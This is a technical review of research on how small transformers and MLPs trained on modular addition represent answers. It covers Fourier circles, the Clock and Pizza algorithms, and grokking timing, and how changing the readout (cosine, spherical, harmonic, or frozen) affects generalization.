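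Several measurements support this description. The map from MLP neurons to logits is the product of the MLP's output weights and the unembedding. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this map with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Along each direction, cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b) explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Replacing the logits with a fitted sum of five cosines lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The strongest evidence is that removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

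A network without attention can compute the same final variables. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that the main directions of a recurrent network's unembedding come in pairs, one pair per frequency, and that the last hidden state supplies the cosine and sine of w(a + b).

### Why networks use several circles

When the output vectors lie on a circle, each one is a corner of their convex hull, so a single frequency k is enough to rank the correct answer first for every input. But for p = 113, its lead over the nearest wrong answer is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Changing k doesn't increase this lead, because it only changes which wrong answers are nearest.

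Adding circles with different frequencies helps because each circle puts different answers next to each other. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 is one step from the correct one, since 14 × 8 = 112. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer is 54 steps away, almost opposite. The table adds the five frequencies one at a time, with equal weight.

| Frequencies | Closest wrong answers | Lead of the correct answer |
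|---|---|---|
| 14 | off by 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | off by 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | off by 55 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | off by 16 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | off by 16 | 2.41 |

A network with one circle would have to multiply these logits by about 3,400 to give the correct answer a probability of 0.99. With all five circles, a factor of 2.7 is enough.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a general version for frequencies drawn at random. The correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

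m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number in the networks McCracken and colleagues trained closely follows a logarithmic curve. Solutions with a single frequency exist, but they report that these appear only at the edge of hyperparameter searches.

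### Clock and Pizza

If the output vectors lie on one circle, the answer whose angle is closest to the hidden state's angle in that plane gets the highest logit. A correct answer therefore requires the hidden state's angle to be within half a step, π/p, of w(a + b), but its length in the plane can be any positive number. With several circles the requirement is looser, because the contributions from the others can outweigh an error in one.

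Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two algorithms that differ in this length. The Clock is the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, and its logits are cos w(a + b − c). The Pizza begins by averaging the two embeddings, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite it. A nonlinear step doubles the angle, which makes the two cases agree, and the logits become

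|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On a 12-hour clock of radius 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which is at 15° and only 0.26 from the centre, and doubles the angle to get 30°. The Clock has to multiply its inputs together, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that output zero for negative inputs (ReLUs).

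The Pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all average to the centre, although their sums differ. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give short vectors and small logits. Other frequencies can compensate, because they make different pairs opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embeddings in a Pizza network with p = 59, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three reached 100%.

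One network used constant attention, which just adds up the inputs, and the other learned its attention. Zhong and colleagues compared them on two measures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to changes in the two embeddings. It was 99% with constant attention, as expected from the Pizza's averaging, and 33% with learned attention. Distance irrelevance is low when the difference a − b largely determines the correct answer's logit. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

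Both formulas use the same circular output vectors. Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually from constant to learned and found sharp transitions between the two kinds of behaviour. On their account, the layers before the readout determine how the network computes the angle, even when the output geometry doesn't change.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 together determine a number mod 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime p has no factors to use in this way, but each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Each circle narrows the answer to an arc, and combining circles singles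 it out. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and MLPs with one to four layers and found that this description fits all of them.

This unifies the two algorithms at a high level, though they still differ at a lower level. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that implement the same search procedure with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that networks with constant and learned attention compute the same intermediate representation. They start from the observation that the input to a first-layer MLP neuron is well approximated by

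cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are its phases for the two numbers. If the phases are equal, this input depends on a and b only through the sum of their embeddings, which fills a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, a group of such neurons keeps all four coordinates, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under either condition, the MLP never receives the finished sum on a circle, as the strict Clock account requires.

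Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on Clock and Pizza models that Zhong's group had published. For one frequency in each model, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed nearly identical discs. They also compared where neurons respond most strongly across hundreds of other networks. By their statistical measure, the distance between the two attention types was 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either type and an MLP that received the embeddings side by side.

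Their results on Zhong's metrics are less favourable to their claim. The distance between the attention types was 0.21 on distance irrelevance but 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, which they call a very strong difference. Neither metric separates every pair of networks, and the scores of those with learned attention vary widely. Some neurons also combine the simple sum above with a term that depends directly on a + b, so the attention layer has already done part of the multiplication. They also trained the two types with different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not account for all of the difference.

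The disc is good evidence against a pure Clock, in which attention finishes the addition before the MLP begins. The remaining differences may still matter, because a component with less than 1% of the variance can affect the answer. Removing the direct a + b term from the MLP's input and measuring accuracy would test this. For now, the evidence fits a range of mixtures better than two separate algorithms or a single uniform one. All of these networks have to give the readout the same angle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the logits of both attention types form a ring with some thickness, which is what a correct angle with a varying length would produce.

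### Why output phases are twice input phases

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how individual neurons match the output vectors. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on all pairs for p = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, w. Its input weight for the number n followed cos(wn + φ), and its output weight for the answer c followed cos(wc + ψ), where ψ was twice φ.

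The algebra is simplest for neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues use for most of their theory. The neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

Squaring doubles the second angle, which produces the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by an output weight of cos(wc + 2φ) gives, up to a constant factor,

cos w(a + b − c) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ).

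The first term is the desired logit. It does not depend on φ, so it adds up across neurons. The second term varies with φ and cancels when the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, as they were in the trained networks. With an unrelated output phase, the first term would cancel too.

A factor of cos²(w(a − b)/2), the square of the Pizza's factor, remains in front. If all 11 frequencies have equal weight, this factor creates false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the peak at the correct answer. He and colleagues therefore call the network's output a flawed indicator of the sum.

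The input weights need not be exact cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that ReLU MLPs learn weights that follow square waves almost perfectly, switching between a high and a low value. The neurons that mattered were also periodic here. Switching off the unstructured neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average across 15 runs.

### From a circle to a simplex

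Neural collapse, a well-known result about classifiers, predicts a very different arrangement of output vectors. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020. Late in training, when all classes are equally common, the hidden states of each class converge to a single point. These points, and the output vectors aligned with them, form a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle. With 97 classes, the simplex needs 96 dimensions, and the cosine between any two output vectors is −1/96.

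Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained an MLP on modular addition with p = 97 and found a two-dimensional arrangement instead, with both the embeddings and the output vectors on circles. They explain this as a trade-off between separating the classes and keeping the weights simple. They measure complexity by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, because weight decay on two matrices multiplied together amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product. For output vectors of length 1, the nuclear norm is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex. In their example, the simplex's loss is only about 0.24 lower, so a penalty coefficient above roughly 0.003 favours the circle.

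That example fixes the logits at a very small scale, where the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.02 from the circle and 0.03 from the simplex. A trained network is far more confident, and at that confidence a single circle needs a very large nuclear norm. For p = 113, with hidden states of length 1 and output vectors long enough to give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the nuclear norm is about 51,000 for one circle, 1,040 for the simplex and 450 for the five circles of Nanda and colleagues. The trade-off explains why a low-dimensional code can do better than the simplex, but at realistic confidence several circles do better than one.

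The circle and the simplex are two ends of the same scale. If the output vectors for p = 97 use all 48 possible frequencies equally, the inner product of the vectors for c and c′ is

Σ cos(2πk(c − c′)/97), summed over k from 1 to 48.

This is 48 when c and c′ are the same and −1/2 otherwise, so the cosine between different vectors is −1/96. Using every circle equally therefore produces exactly the simplex that neural collapse predicts.

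The layers before the readout affect where a network falls on this scale. McCracken and colleagues report that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all the frequencies, and that adding either an embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number. In these experiments the architecture before the readout shaped the output vectors, while Tan and colleagues propose the reverse influence during training.

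### Which layer settles first

Tan and colleagues argue that the output vectors settle into a plane first and then draw the embeddings into it. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is

Σ (p_c − y_c) u_c, summed over all answers c,

where p_c is the network's probability for c, and y_c is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is a combination of output vectors. If they all lie in one plane, the gradient does too. Tan and colleagues approximate the hidden state as a fixed linear map of the two summed embeddings. The loss can then move the embeddings only within a corresponding plane, while weight decay shrinks everything outside it.

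The gradient formula is exact, but the linear approximation leaves out the nonlinearity, which is essential. When the embeddings have equal length and lie on a circle, the sum of two embeddings points towards the correct output for only about half the pairs and directly away from it for the rest. The absolute value in the Pizza algorithm corrects this. In a network with a nonlinear layer, the way gradients pass from the hidden state back to the embeddings varies from pair to pair, so the plane restricts the embeddings less strictly than in the approximation.

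The argument also doesn't show that the output vectors settle first. Tan and colleagues support that claim largely with earlier studies, including *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025), which examines how embeddings and the weights that follow them depend on each other during training. One reason to expect the embeddings to settle later is that each number's embedding gets a training signal only from pairs that contain that number. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, a given number appears in about 68 of some 3,830 training pairs, while every pair affects every output vector. But they used a version of Adam, which largely evens out differences in gradient size, so the number of pairs alone doesn't determine how fast an embedding settles.

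In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the hidden states and the readout separately during training on modular addition and two other tasks that show grokking. For the hidden states, they measured the smallest number of dimensions a random projection could keep while leaving the classes linearly separable. This number fell gradually, and part of the fall came before test accuracy began to rise: 20 to 80% on training data and 5 to 50% on test data, depending on the task and the network. The hidden states were therefore already improving while the network appeared only to memorize.

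Chou and colleagues measured how closely the similarity between hidden states corresponded to whether their labels matched, which indicates how effectively gradient descent can improve the readout. Over the same period, the correspondence was much stronger on training data than on test data, and the gap was typically widest between perfect training accuracy and the start of generalization. This supports the idea that the readout adapts quickly, but to the training set. The measure describes the gradient on the output vectors rather than their positions, so it can't show whether they had already formed a circle.

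In Hwang and Park's experiments, the network first memorizes, then learns symmetries such as a + b = b + a, and generalizes during this second stage. The embeddings take on a visible geometric shape only afterwards, whereas Tan and colleagues place the alignment of the embeddings before generalization. The difference may partly come from how each group detects structure. Hwang and Park looked at the main directions of variation, and they acknowledge that the shape can arise earlier but usually becomes visible only after the embeddings have lost dimensions. Nanda and colleagues found that the generalizing mechanism forms gradually, before weight decay removes the memorized answers and test accuracy jumps. A circle could therefore be present among the embeddings while larger, memorized components still hide it.

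He and colleagues describe a process in which neither layer comes first. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner tends to be one that starts out large and whose output phase is already close to twice its input phase. The random initial output weights therefore help determine which frequency a neuron learns, but only together with the input weights. Their proof covers simplified training from small initial weights. Recording the frequencies in both the embedding and the unembedding throughout a run that shows grokking would directly test whether either layer comes first.

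### Other decoders and tied weights

Embeddings for addition can form a line instead of a circle. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues studied a toy model that adds two embeddings and passes the result to a nonlinear decoder, a small MLP. On ordinary addition, without wrapping around, the embeddings formed an evenly spaced line. This works because the sum of two points on such a line depends only on a + b, and the decoder can map that sum to an answer.

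The contrast with the circle depends on the task as well as the decoder. With p = 113, sums of 5 and 118 have the same answer, so a decoder reading positions on a line would also have to map both positions to the same output. An MLP can do this, and Zhong and colleagues list lines and more complicated curves among the embeddings their networks learned for modular addition. A final linear readout therefore doesn't force the embeddings onto a circle if there are enough nonlinear steps in between.

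No published study of modular addition appears to have varied only whether the embedding and unembedding are tied. Nanda and colleagues left them untied. The formulas for the Clock and the Pizza would both allow tying, since each gives a number the same angle as an input and as an output. An experiment that changed only the tying could show whether it affects which frequencies a network learns, how soon the network generalizes, or how much of the multiplication its attention performs.

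## Changing the readout in small arithmetic networks

A network trained on modular addition normally learns its output vectors along with its other weights, so the circles those vectors form could be a cause or an effect of its algorithm. Changing the readout before training helps to tell which. Researchers have tried fixing the lengths of the vectors, scoring answers by distance instead of inner product, and freezing the output vectors during training.

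### Fixed lengths

A cosine readout gives the answer c the logit

z_c = τ (h · u_c) / (|h| |u_c|),

where τ is a constant called the logit scale. The lengths of the vectors have no effect, and every logit lies between −τ and τ. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, combined this readout, at τ = 10, with a spherical residual stream, which the network rescales to length 1 after every attention and MLP layer:

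x ← (x + F(x)) / |x + F(x)|.

Yildirim suspected that networks use the length of their vectors to memorize training pairs, and that holding that length constant would shorten the delay before they generalize. Yildirim tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition mod 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the training data) each type of network took to generalize, averaged over ten networks.

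| Learning rate | Standard network with LayerNorm | Spherical, with weight decay | Spherical, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,400 | 2,480 |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 | 1,560 | 820 |

The readout alone does not explain the difference. When Yildirim normalized only the unembedding of the LayerNorm network, the long memorization phase remained. In a companion experiment on modular multiplication, every network had a normalized unembedding, and the spherical ones still generalized about 13 times sooner. However, all the spherical networks needed the normalized unembedding to train stably.

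Bounded logits also limit the probabilities. With 113 answers and τ = 10, a network whose output vectors form a simplex can give each correct answer a probability of at most 0.995. The limit is between 0.90 and 0.95 with the five circles that Nanda and colleagues found, weighted equally, and 0.07 with a single circle. An ordinary linear readout has no such limit, because longer vectors can widen a small gap between the correct answer's logit and the others. A cosine readout at this scale should therefore favour arrangements with many frequencies.

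A cosine readout also removes part of the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. With a single frequency, both algorithms produce the same final angle and differ only in the length of the hidden state, which the readout ignores. With several frequencies, rescaling makes only the total length constant, so in the Pizza the circles' relative contributions still vary from one input pair to another.

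Yildirim expected the spherical constraint to favour the Clock because Yildirim saw the Pizza as a fragmented solution that relies on memorization. Another of Yildirim's experiments counts against this view. All ten LayerNorm networks generalized without the long delay when their attention was forced to be uniform, a change that produced the Pizza in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, even though their residual streams were not spherical.

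Yildirim checked which solution the networks had learned by keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the map from MLP neurons to logits. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 99% in both standard and spherical networks. This is good evidence that both types of network learn a solution that uses a few circles. The Clock and the Pizza both fit that description, so the test cannot show which of them a network learned.

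Filters of this general kind can also give misleading results. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) show in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* that keeping only the components of the final hidden state that depend on a + b amounts to averaging over all pairs with the same sum. After this averaging, a lookup table that stores the 3,830 training answers and outputs zero for every other pair scores 100% on the pairs it doesn't store. Yildirim's networks generalize without any filter, so they are not lookup tables, but how they compute the sum remains open.

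The networks show some signs of internal differences. At the strongest frequencies, the cosine and sine of w(a + b) explained up to about 54% of the variance in the LayerNorm network's MLP activations. They explained up to 63% in the spherical network without weight decay, and no more than 29% with it. Weight decay therefore changed the activations under the same readout rule, but these figures alone do not show whether it changed the steps of the computation.

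The spherical design failed on a different task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two matters. Eight of ten LayerNorm networks generalized, after about 40,000 epochs on average. All the spherical networks fitted their training pairs perfectly but stayed near chance on the other pairs for 100,000 epochs. The obstacle must lie in the spherical layers or in the solutions training finds, because the readout allows a solution, since the 120 possible answers can form a simplex in the network's 128 dimensions.

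### Sixteen combinations

Yildirim's comparison changed several properties at once. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated them in a study of 960 training runs. Its core is a set of 160 runs on addition mod 113, covering every combination of four choices with ten random seeds each:

- projection, which rescales the residual stream to length 1 after the embedding and after every layer
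- row normalization, which gives every output vector length 1
- a logit scale of 10 or 1
- weight decay of 1 or 0.

The networks had one layer and no LayerNorm or RMSNorm. A run succeeded if its accuracy on unseen pairs, checked every 200 epochs, exceeded 95% at least once within 50,000 epochs. The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean epoch at which they crossed 95%.

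| Output vectors | Logit scale | Weight decay | Without projection | With projection | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 1 | Yes | 2 (44,100) | 10 (4,500) | 9.8 |
| Any length | 10 | Yes | 10 (21,900) | 10 (2,760) | 7.9 |
| Length 1 | 1 | Yes | 10 (24,680) | 10 (660) | 37.4 |
| Length 1 | 10 | Yes | 10 (9,420) | 10 (820) | 11.5 |
| Any length | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | – |
| Any length | 10 | No | 0 | 0 | – |
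| Length 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 9 (911) | – |
| Length 1 | 10 | No | 0 | 10 (1,240) | – |

Projection made networks with weight decay generalize 8 to 37 times sooner, but it wasn't required, since three of the four combinations with weight decay succeeded in every run without it. Runs with projection but neither row normalization nor weight decay all failed.

In all six combinations with no successes, the logits can grow without limit or penalty. A network that already fits its training pairs can then keep lowering its loss by lengthening its hidden states or output vectors, without changing any of its answers. Yildirim, drawing on work by Prieto and colleagues (2025), argues that this growth leads to numerical problems in the softmax that can delay or prevent generalization. Weight decay penalizes the growth, and projection combined with row normalization prevents it. Every combination with at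 least one of these two protections had some successful runs.

Hampton and colleagues stress that projection changes the length of the final hidden state as well as its geometry, so a spherical shape may not be the reason for the speed. One of their controls used row normalization, a logit scale of 10, no weight decay, and initial embeddings with sines and cosines built in. All ten projected networks succeeded, and none did with LayerNorm, RMSNorm or no normalization. But RMSNorm produces vectors of length √128, about 11.3, before training changes its gains. The logits in that network can therefore reach 113, compared with 10 in the projected networks, and growing gains can raise them further.

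A separate sweep shows that the logit scale by itself affects how many epochs networks need. With projection, row normalization and weight decay, networks took 580 to 820 epochs on average at scales from 1 to 10, but 5,480 at 50 and 7,422 at 100.

The results at a scale of 1 are surprising because these networks can never give the correct answer a high probability. With projection and row normalization, that probability can reach at most 0.024 if the output vectors form a simplex and 0.019 if they form a single circle, compared with 0.009 for a random guess. Yet this combination, when trained with weight decay, generalized faster than any other of the sixteen. It also closely matches the low-confidence setting in which Tan and colleagues argued that weight decay favours a circle over a simplex, so examining these networks' output vectors would be a fair test of their argument.

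Changes outside the readout can also shorten the delay. Hampton and colleagues' baseline, which has a linear readout and weight decay but no projection, succeeded two times in ten. Making its attention uniform raised this to ten in ten, at a mean of 4,880 epochs.

### Where the fast configuration fails

Hampton and colleagues also tested the full spherical configuration on other tasks, primes and depths. It uses projection, row normalization, a logit scale of 10, no weight decay, and initial embeddings that include sines and cosines at five frequencies. One-layer networks succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication mod 113 and on addition mod 97, but in only one run on subtraction mod 113 and none on addition mod 59.

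Subtraction needs the same circles of output vectors as addition, but with the hidden state at the angle w(a − b) instead of w(a + b). The readout suits both tasks equally well, so the difficulty of subtraction has to come from the earlier layers or their training. Those layers have to distinguish a from b to subtract, which they don't have to do to add.

A shortage of training data, rather than geometry, might explain the failure at p = 59. Thirty percent of the pairs gives about 18 training examples per answer when p is 59, compared with 34 when p is 113. Hampton and colleagues ran no baseline at p = 59, so a standard network might have failed too. They also used the same five built-in frequencies for every prime, and they suggest varying these in future tests.

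Greater depth made the configuration unreliable.

| Layers | Baseline successes | Baseline mean epoch | Spherical successes | Spherical mean epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 44,100 | 10 | 720 |
| 2 | 10 | 16,660 | 9 | 2,378 |
| 4 | 8 | 10,650 | 2 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 8,240 | 10 | 14,060 |
| 8 | 9 | 8,267 | 3 | 7,533 |
| 10 | 10 | 16,620 | 0 | – |
| 16 | 10 | 13,080 | 0 | – |

The spherical networks failed most often at depths where the baseline did well. The two configurations differ in several ways, so the table does not show which component is responsible.

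Networks that crossed the threshold also did not always stay above it. In 100 more runs, Hampton and colleagues varied the random seed and the choice of training pairs, and trained every network for the full 50,000 epochs. With two layers, all 25 spherical networks crossed the threshold, after 1,608 epochs on average, and all 25 baselines did so after an average of 18,368. At the end of training, 20 spherical networks and 23 baselines were above it. The five spherical networks that had fallen below it still answered every training pair correctly.

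These results concern speed and reliability. Hampton and colleagues state that their factorial analysis did not identify the learned circuit, so a network that generalizes in 660 epochs may or may not use the same algorithm as one that needs 44,100.

### Scoring by distance

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced the inner product with the distance d_c = |h − u_c| between the hidden state and each output vector. The probability of the answer c is

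p_c = d_c⁻ⁿ / Σ d_v⁻ⁿ, summed over all answers v,

where n is a fixed exponent, and the loss is −ln p_c for the correct answer. If h coincides with the correct output vector, that answer has probability 1. Ordinary softmax only approaches 1 as the logits grow without limit. Multiplying the hidden states and the output vectors by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network gains nothing by making both longer.

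Using distance also makes the geometry more meaningful, because fewer arrangements of the vectors produce the same predictions. With a linear readout, an invertible map of the hidden states can compensate for almost any distortion of the output vectors. With a harmonic readout, the predictions stay the same only under changes that preserve the ratios of distances, such as rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling.

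Baek and colleagues illustrate the advantages with five points in a plane, each in its own class, four of them surrounding the fifth at (0, 0). When they trained only the readout, the harmonic version fitted all five points, but the standard version could not classify the central one. They attribute this failure to the central point not being linearly separable from the others.

The obstacle is that the standard layer has no biases. At (0, 0) every inner product is zero, so all five classes get a probability of 0.2 whatever their vectors are. Adding biases solves the problem, as it did for integers on a line. A softmax over the negative squared distances −β|h − u_c|²/2, where β is a scale, gives the same probabilities as a linear readout with output vectors βu_c and biases −β|u_c|²/2, because the |h|² term cancels.

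Suppose the outer points are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and β = 20. At the centre, the central class has a logit of 0 and each of the others has a logit of −10, so the central class has a probability of 0.9998. At (1, 0), the correct class has a logit of 10 and the central class has a logit of 0, so the correct class has an even higher probability. A linear layer with biases therefore solves this example too.

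Harmonic probabilities fall as a power of the distance, whereas these fall exponentially, but both rules choose the nearest output vector. A linear readout with biases can therefore divide hidden space into answers in every way a harmonic readout can. Any advantage the harmonic readout has in a full network must come from training.

### Circles, trees and lattices

Baek and colleagues trained MLPs and two-layer transformers with 16-dimensional embeddings on five tasks, using n = 1 for the harmonic versions:

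- finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid
- addition mod 31
- deciding whether two numbers leave the same remainder on division by 5
- naming relatives in a family tree of 127 people
- combining rearrangements of four objects.

They examined the first two principal components of the embeddings, the two directions with the most variance. On modular addition, nearly all the harmonic MLPs formed a single, purely two-dimensional circle, while the standard MLPs often formed no clear circle. On the grid task, two components captured all the variance in the harmonic models, which almost always recovered the grid. Only the harmonic MLP recovered the family tree. The difference was smaller in transformers. On modular addition, harmonic and standard transformers formed circles about equally often, although the harmonic circles usually captured more of the variance.

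Depending on the task, harmonic models needed about as much training data as standard models or much less, and they usually generalized sooner after fitting the training pairs. The modular addition results resemble those of Hampton and colleagues. The standard MLP often failed to generalize without weight decay and did so after a long delay with strong weight decay, while the harmonic MLP generalized quickly. Bounded logits and harmonic loss both remove the benefit of making vectors ever longer, which may be why both shorten the delay.

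Harmonic loss also reduces the disadvantage of using a single circle. To give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 from one circle of 31 output vectors, a linear readout needs the product of the lengths of h and u_c to be about 260. With a simplex, it needs only 7.7, which is 33 times less. A harmonic readout with n = 1 can use a circle of any size, but the hidden state has to be very close to the correct vector. It must be within 0.00029 on a circle of radius 1, and within 0.00048 on a simplex of the same radius. Switching to a simplex relaxes this requirement by a factor of only 1.7, so adding more circles helps a harmonic network much less. Baek and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the single circles they found.

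The need for precision also affects the earlier layers. A linear readout works with the Pizza's varying lengths if the angle is right. A harmonic readout gives high probability only if every pair with the same sum ends near the same point, so the earlier layers have to even out the lengths. Measuring distance irrelevance in harmonic networks would show whether the layers do this, because it is low when the correct answer's logit depends strongly on a − b.

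Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, tested other distances, mostly on images and text. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between h and u_c, gave the best overall results in most comparisons. They also report that it reduced grokking-like behaviour in small modular addition experiments.

They prove that a finite best solution exists for distances that double when both vectors double in length. This covers Euclidean distance but not cosine distance, which ignores length. They also describe the language model experiments as using an ordinary softmax over negative distances instead of the inverse powers in the harmonic formula. With that rule, the correct answer's probability stays below 1 even when h equals the answer's vector. Results from these models are therefore weak evidence about the harmonic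 rule.

### Frozen output vectors

When an experimenter fixes the output vectors before training, only the rest of the network can adapt. Outside arithmetic, networks often adapt well. In 2018 Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry showed that image classifiers lose little or no accuracy on most tasks when their final layer is fixed apart from an overall scale. They also ran a language modelling experiment with fixed word vectors, according to *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026). Tokarchuk and Niculae later studied translation models that output a vector and choose the word whose vector matches it best. They found that random word vectors could outperform carefully pretrained ones, especially with large datasets.

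Recent work on language models has often frozen the input embedding rather than the unembedding. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* uses fixed input codes but keeps a full, trainable unembedding. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), models learned successfully with frozen input embeddings made from images of characters. Models with frozen embeddings made from random pixels also learned successfully, but much more slowly. Neither result shows how freezing the unembedding would affect the algorithm a model learns.

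The closest experiment on arithmetic is by Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They froze the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values and trained only the embedding and unembedding matrices. With 1,024 dimensions, the network reached perfect accuracy on addition mod 199. When they froze the unembedding too and trained only the embeddings, accuracy was 68.3% on training pairs and 1.2% on unseen ones. Training only the embeddings did reach 100% accuracy on ten-digit addition, where the network outputs one digit at a time.

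These results do not show that random output vectors prevent modular addition. In 1,024 dimensions, 199 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so any set of 199 logits is available to some hidden state. In particular, there are directions g and g′ with

u_c · g = cos wc and u_c · g′ = sin wc for every answer c.

The hidden state cos(w(a + b)) g + sin(w(a + b)) g′ then gives the logits cos w(a + b − c), exactly as in the Clock. Random vectors therefore contain a circle for every frequency, if the layers can write along the right directions. A trained MLP could do so by changing its output weights, but the MLP in this experiment was frozen. A trainable unembedding can adapt to the directions that the frozen layers use.

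The same construction would fit in Nanda and colleagues' network, which has 113 answers and 128 dimensions. Random output vectors would leave 15 dimensions that don't affect the logits. The embeddings could keep their five circles in 10 of these, and the MLP could write the sum into the 113 dimensions that do affect the logits. A frozen random unembedding would therefore not rule out the Fourier algorithm.

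Changing the readout could still affect which frequencies training favours. The nuclear-norm penalty in Tan and colleagues' argument arises only when weight decay acts on both the output matrix and the weights before it. If the output vectors are frozen, perpendicular and of length 1, weight decay penalizes only the weights before them. The penalty then depends on the Frobenius norm of the product of the two matrices, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

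For p = 113, a probability of 0.99 and features of length 1, the five-circle solution has a smaller nuclear norm than the simplex solution, but a larger Frobenius norm (144 compared with about 98). In this simplified account, freezing the output vectors should lead networks to use more frequencies. No published study appears to have tested this by training the inner layers of a modular addition network under a frozen random or designed unembedding.

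The random transformers also show how hard it is to identify an algorithm from summary scores. When Zhong and Andreas trained both the embedding and the unembedding, the embeddings formed circles, and they judged the solution Clock-like because gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance were both 0.88. But compared with the networks of Zhong and colleagues, the random transformer resembles the Clock on distance irrelevance and the Pizza on gradient symmetricity.

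### Freezing a readout after training

Janati and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113, using Muon, a recent optimizer, for the attention and MLP weights and AdamW for the embedding and unembedding. The networks generalized but later suffered sudden losses of accuracy. From one saved state, the network failed within 710 steps when nothing was frozen. Freezing the unembedding, which had already learned the task, kept accuracy on unseen pairs at 100% for the full 2,000 steps of the test. Freezing only the token embeddings delayed the failure by 200 steps.

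To find the damaging change, they recombined networks from immediately before and after five such failures. The old unembedding still worked on the new hidden states, but the new unembedding failed on the old ones. The hidden states had developed a very large average μ, with a length above 10,000. If an update changes the unembedding by ΔW, the logits change by

ΔW h = ΔW (h − μ) + ΔW μ.

The last term is the same for every input, so it acts as an unwanted bias on each answer. In one network, this term alone reduced accuracy from 100% to 0.93%, while the other term left it at 100%.

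In networks whose accuracy on unseen pairs had collapsed, a new linear readout fitted only to training pairs restored that accuracy to 98 to 100%. The hidden states still held the answer in an accessible form. Chou and colleagues found a related effect in a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They traced the apparent delay in generalization to an unusual training setup that damaged the hidden states early on and left the readout poorly matched to them. The timing of changes in test accuracy can therefore depend on factors that have little to do with the algorithm.

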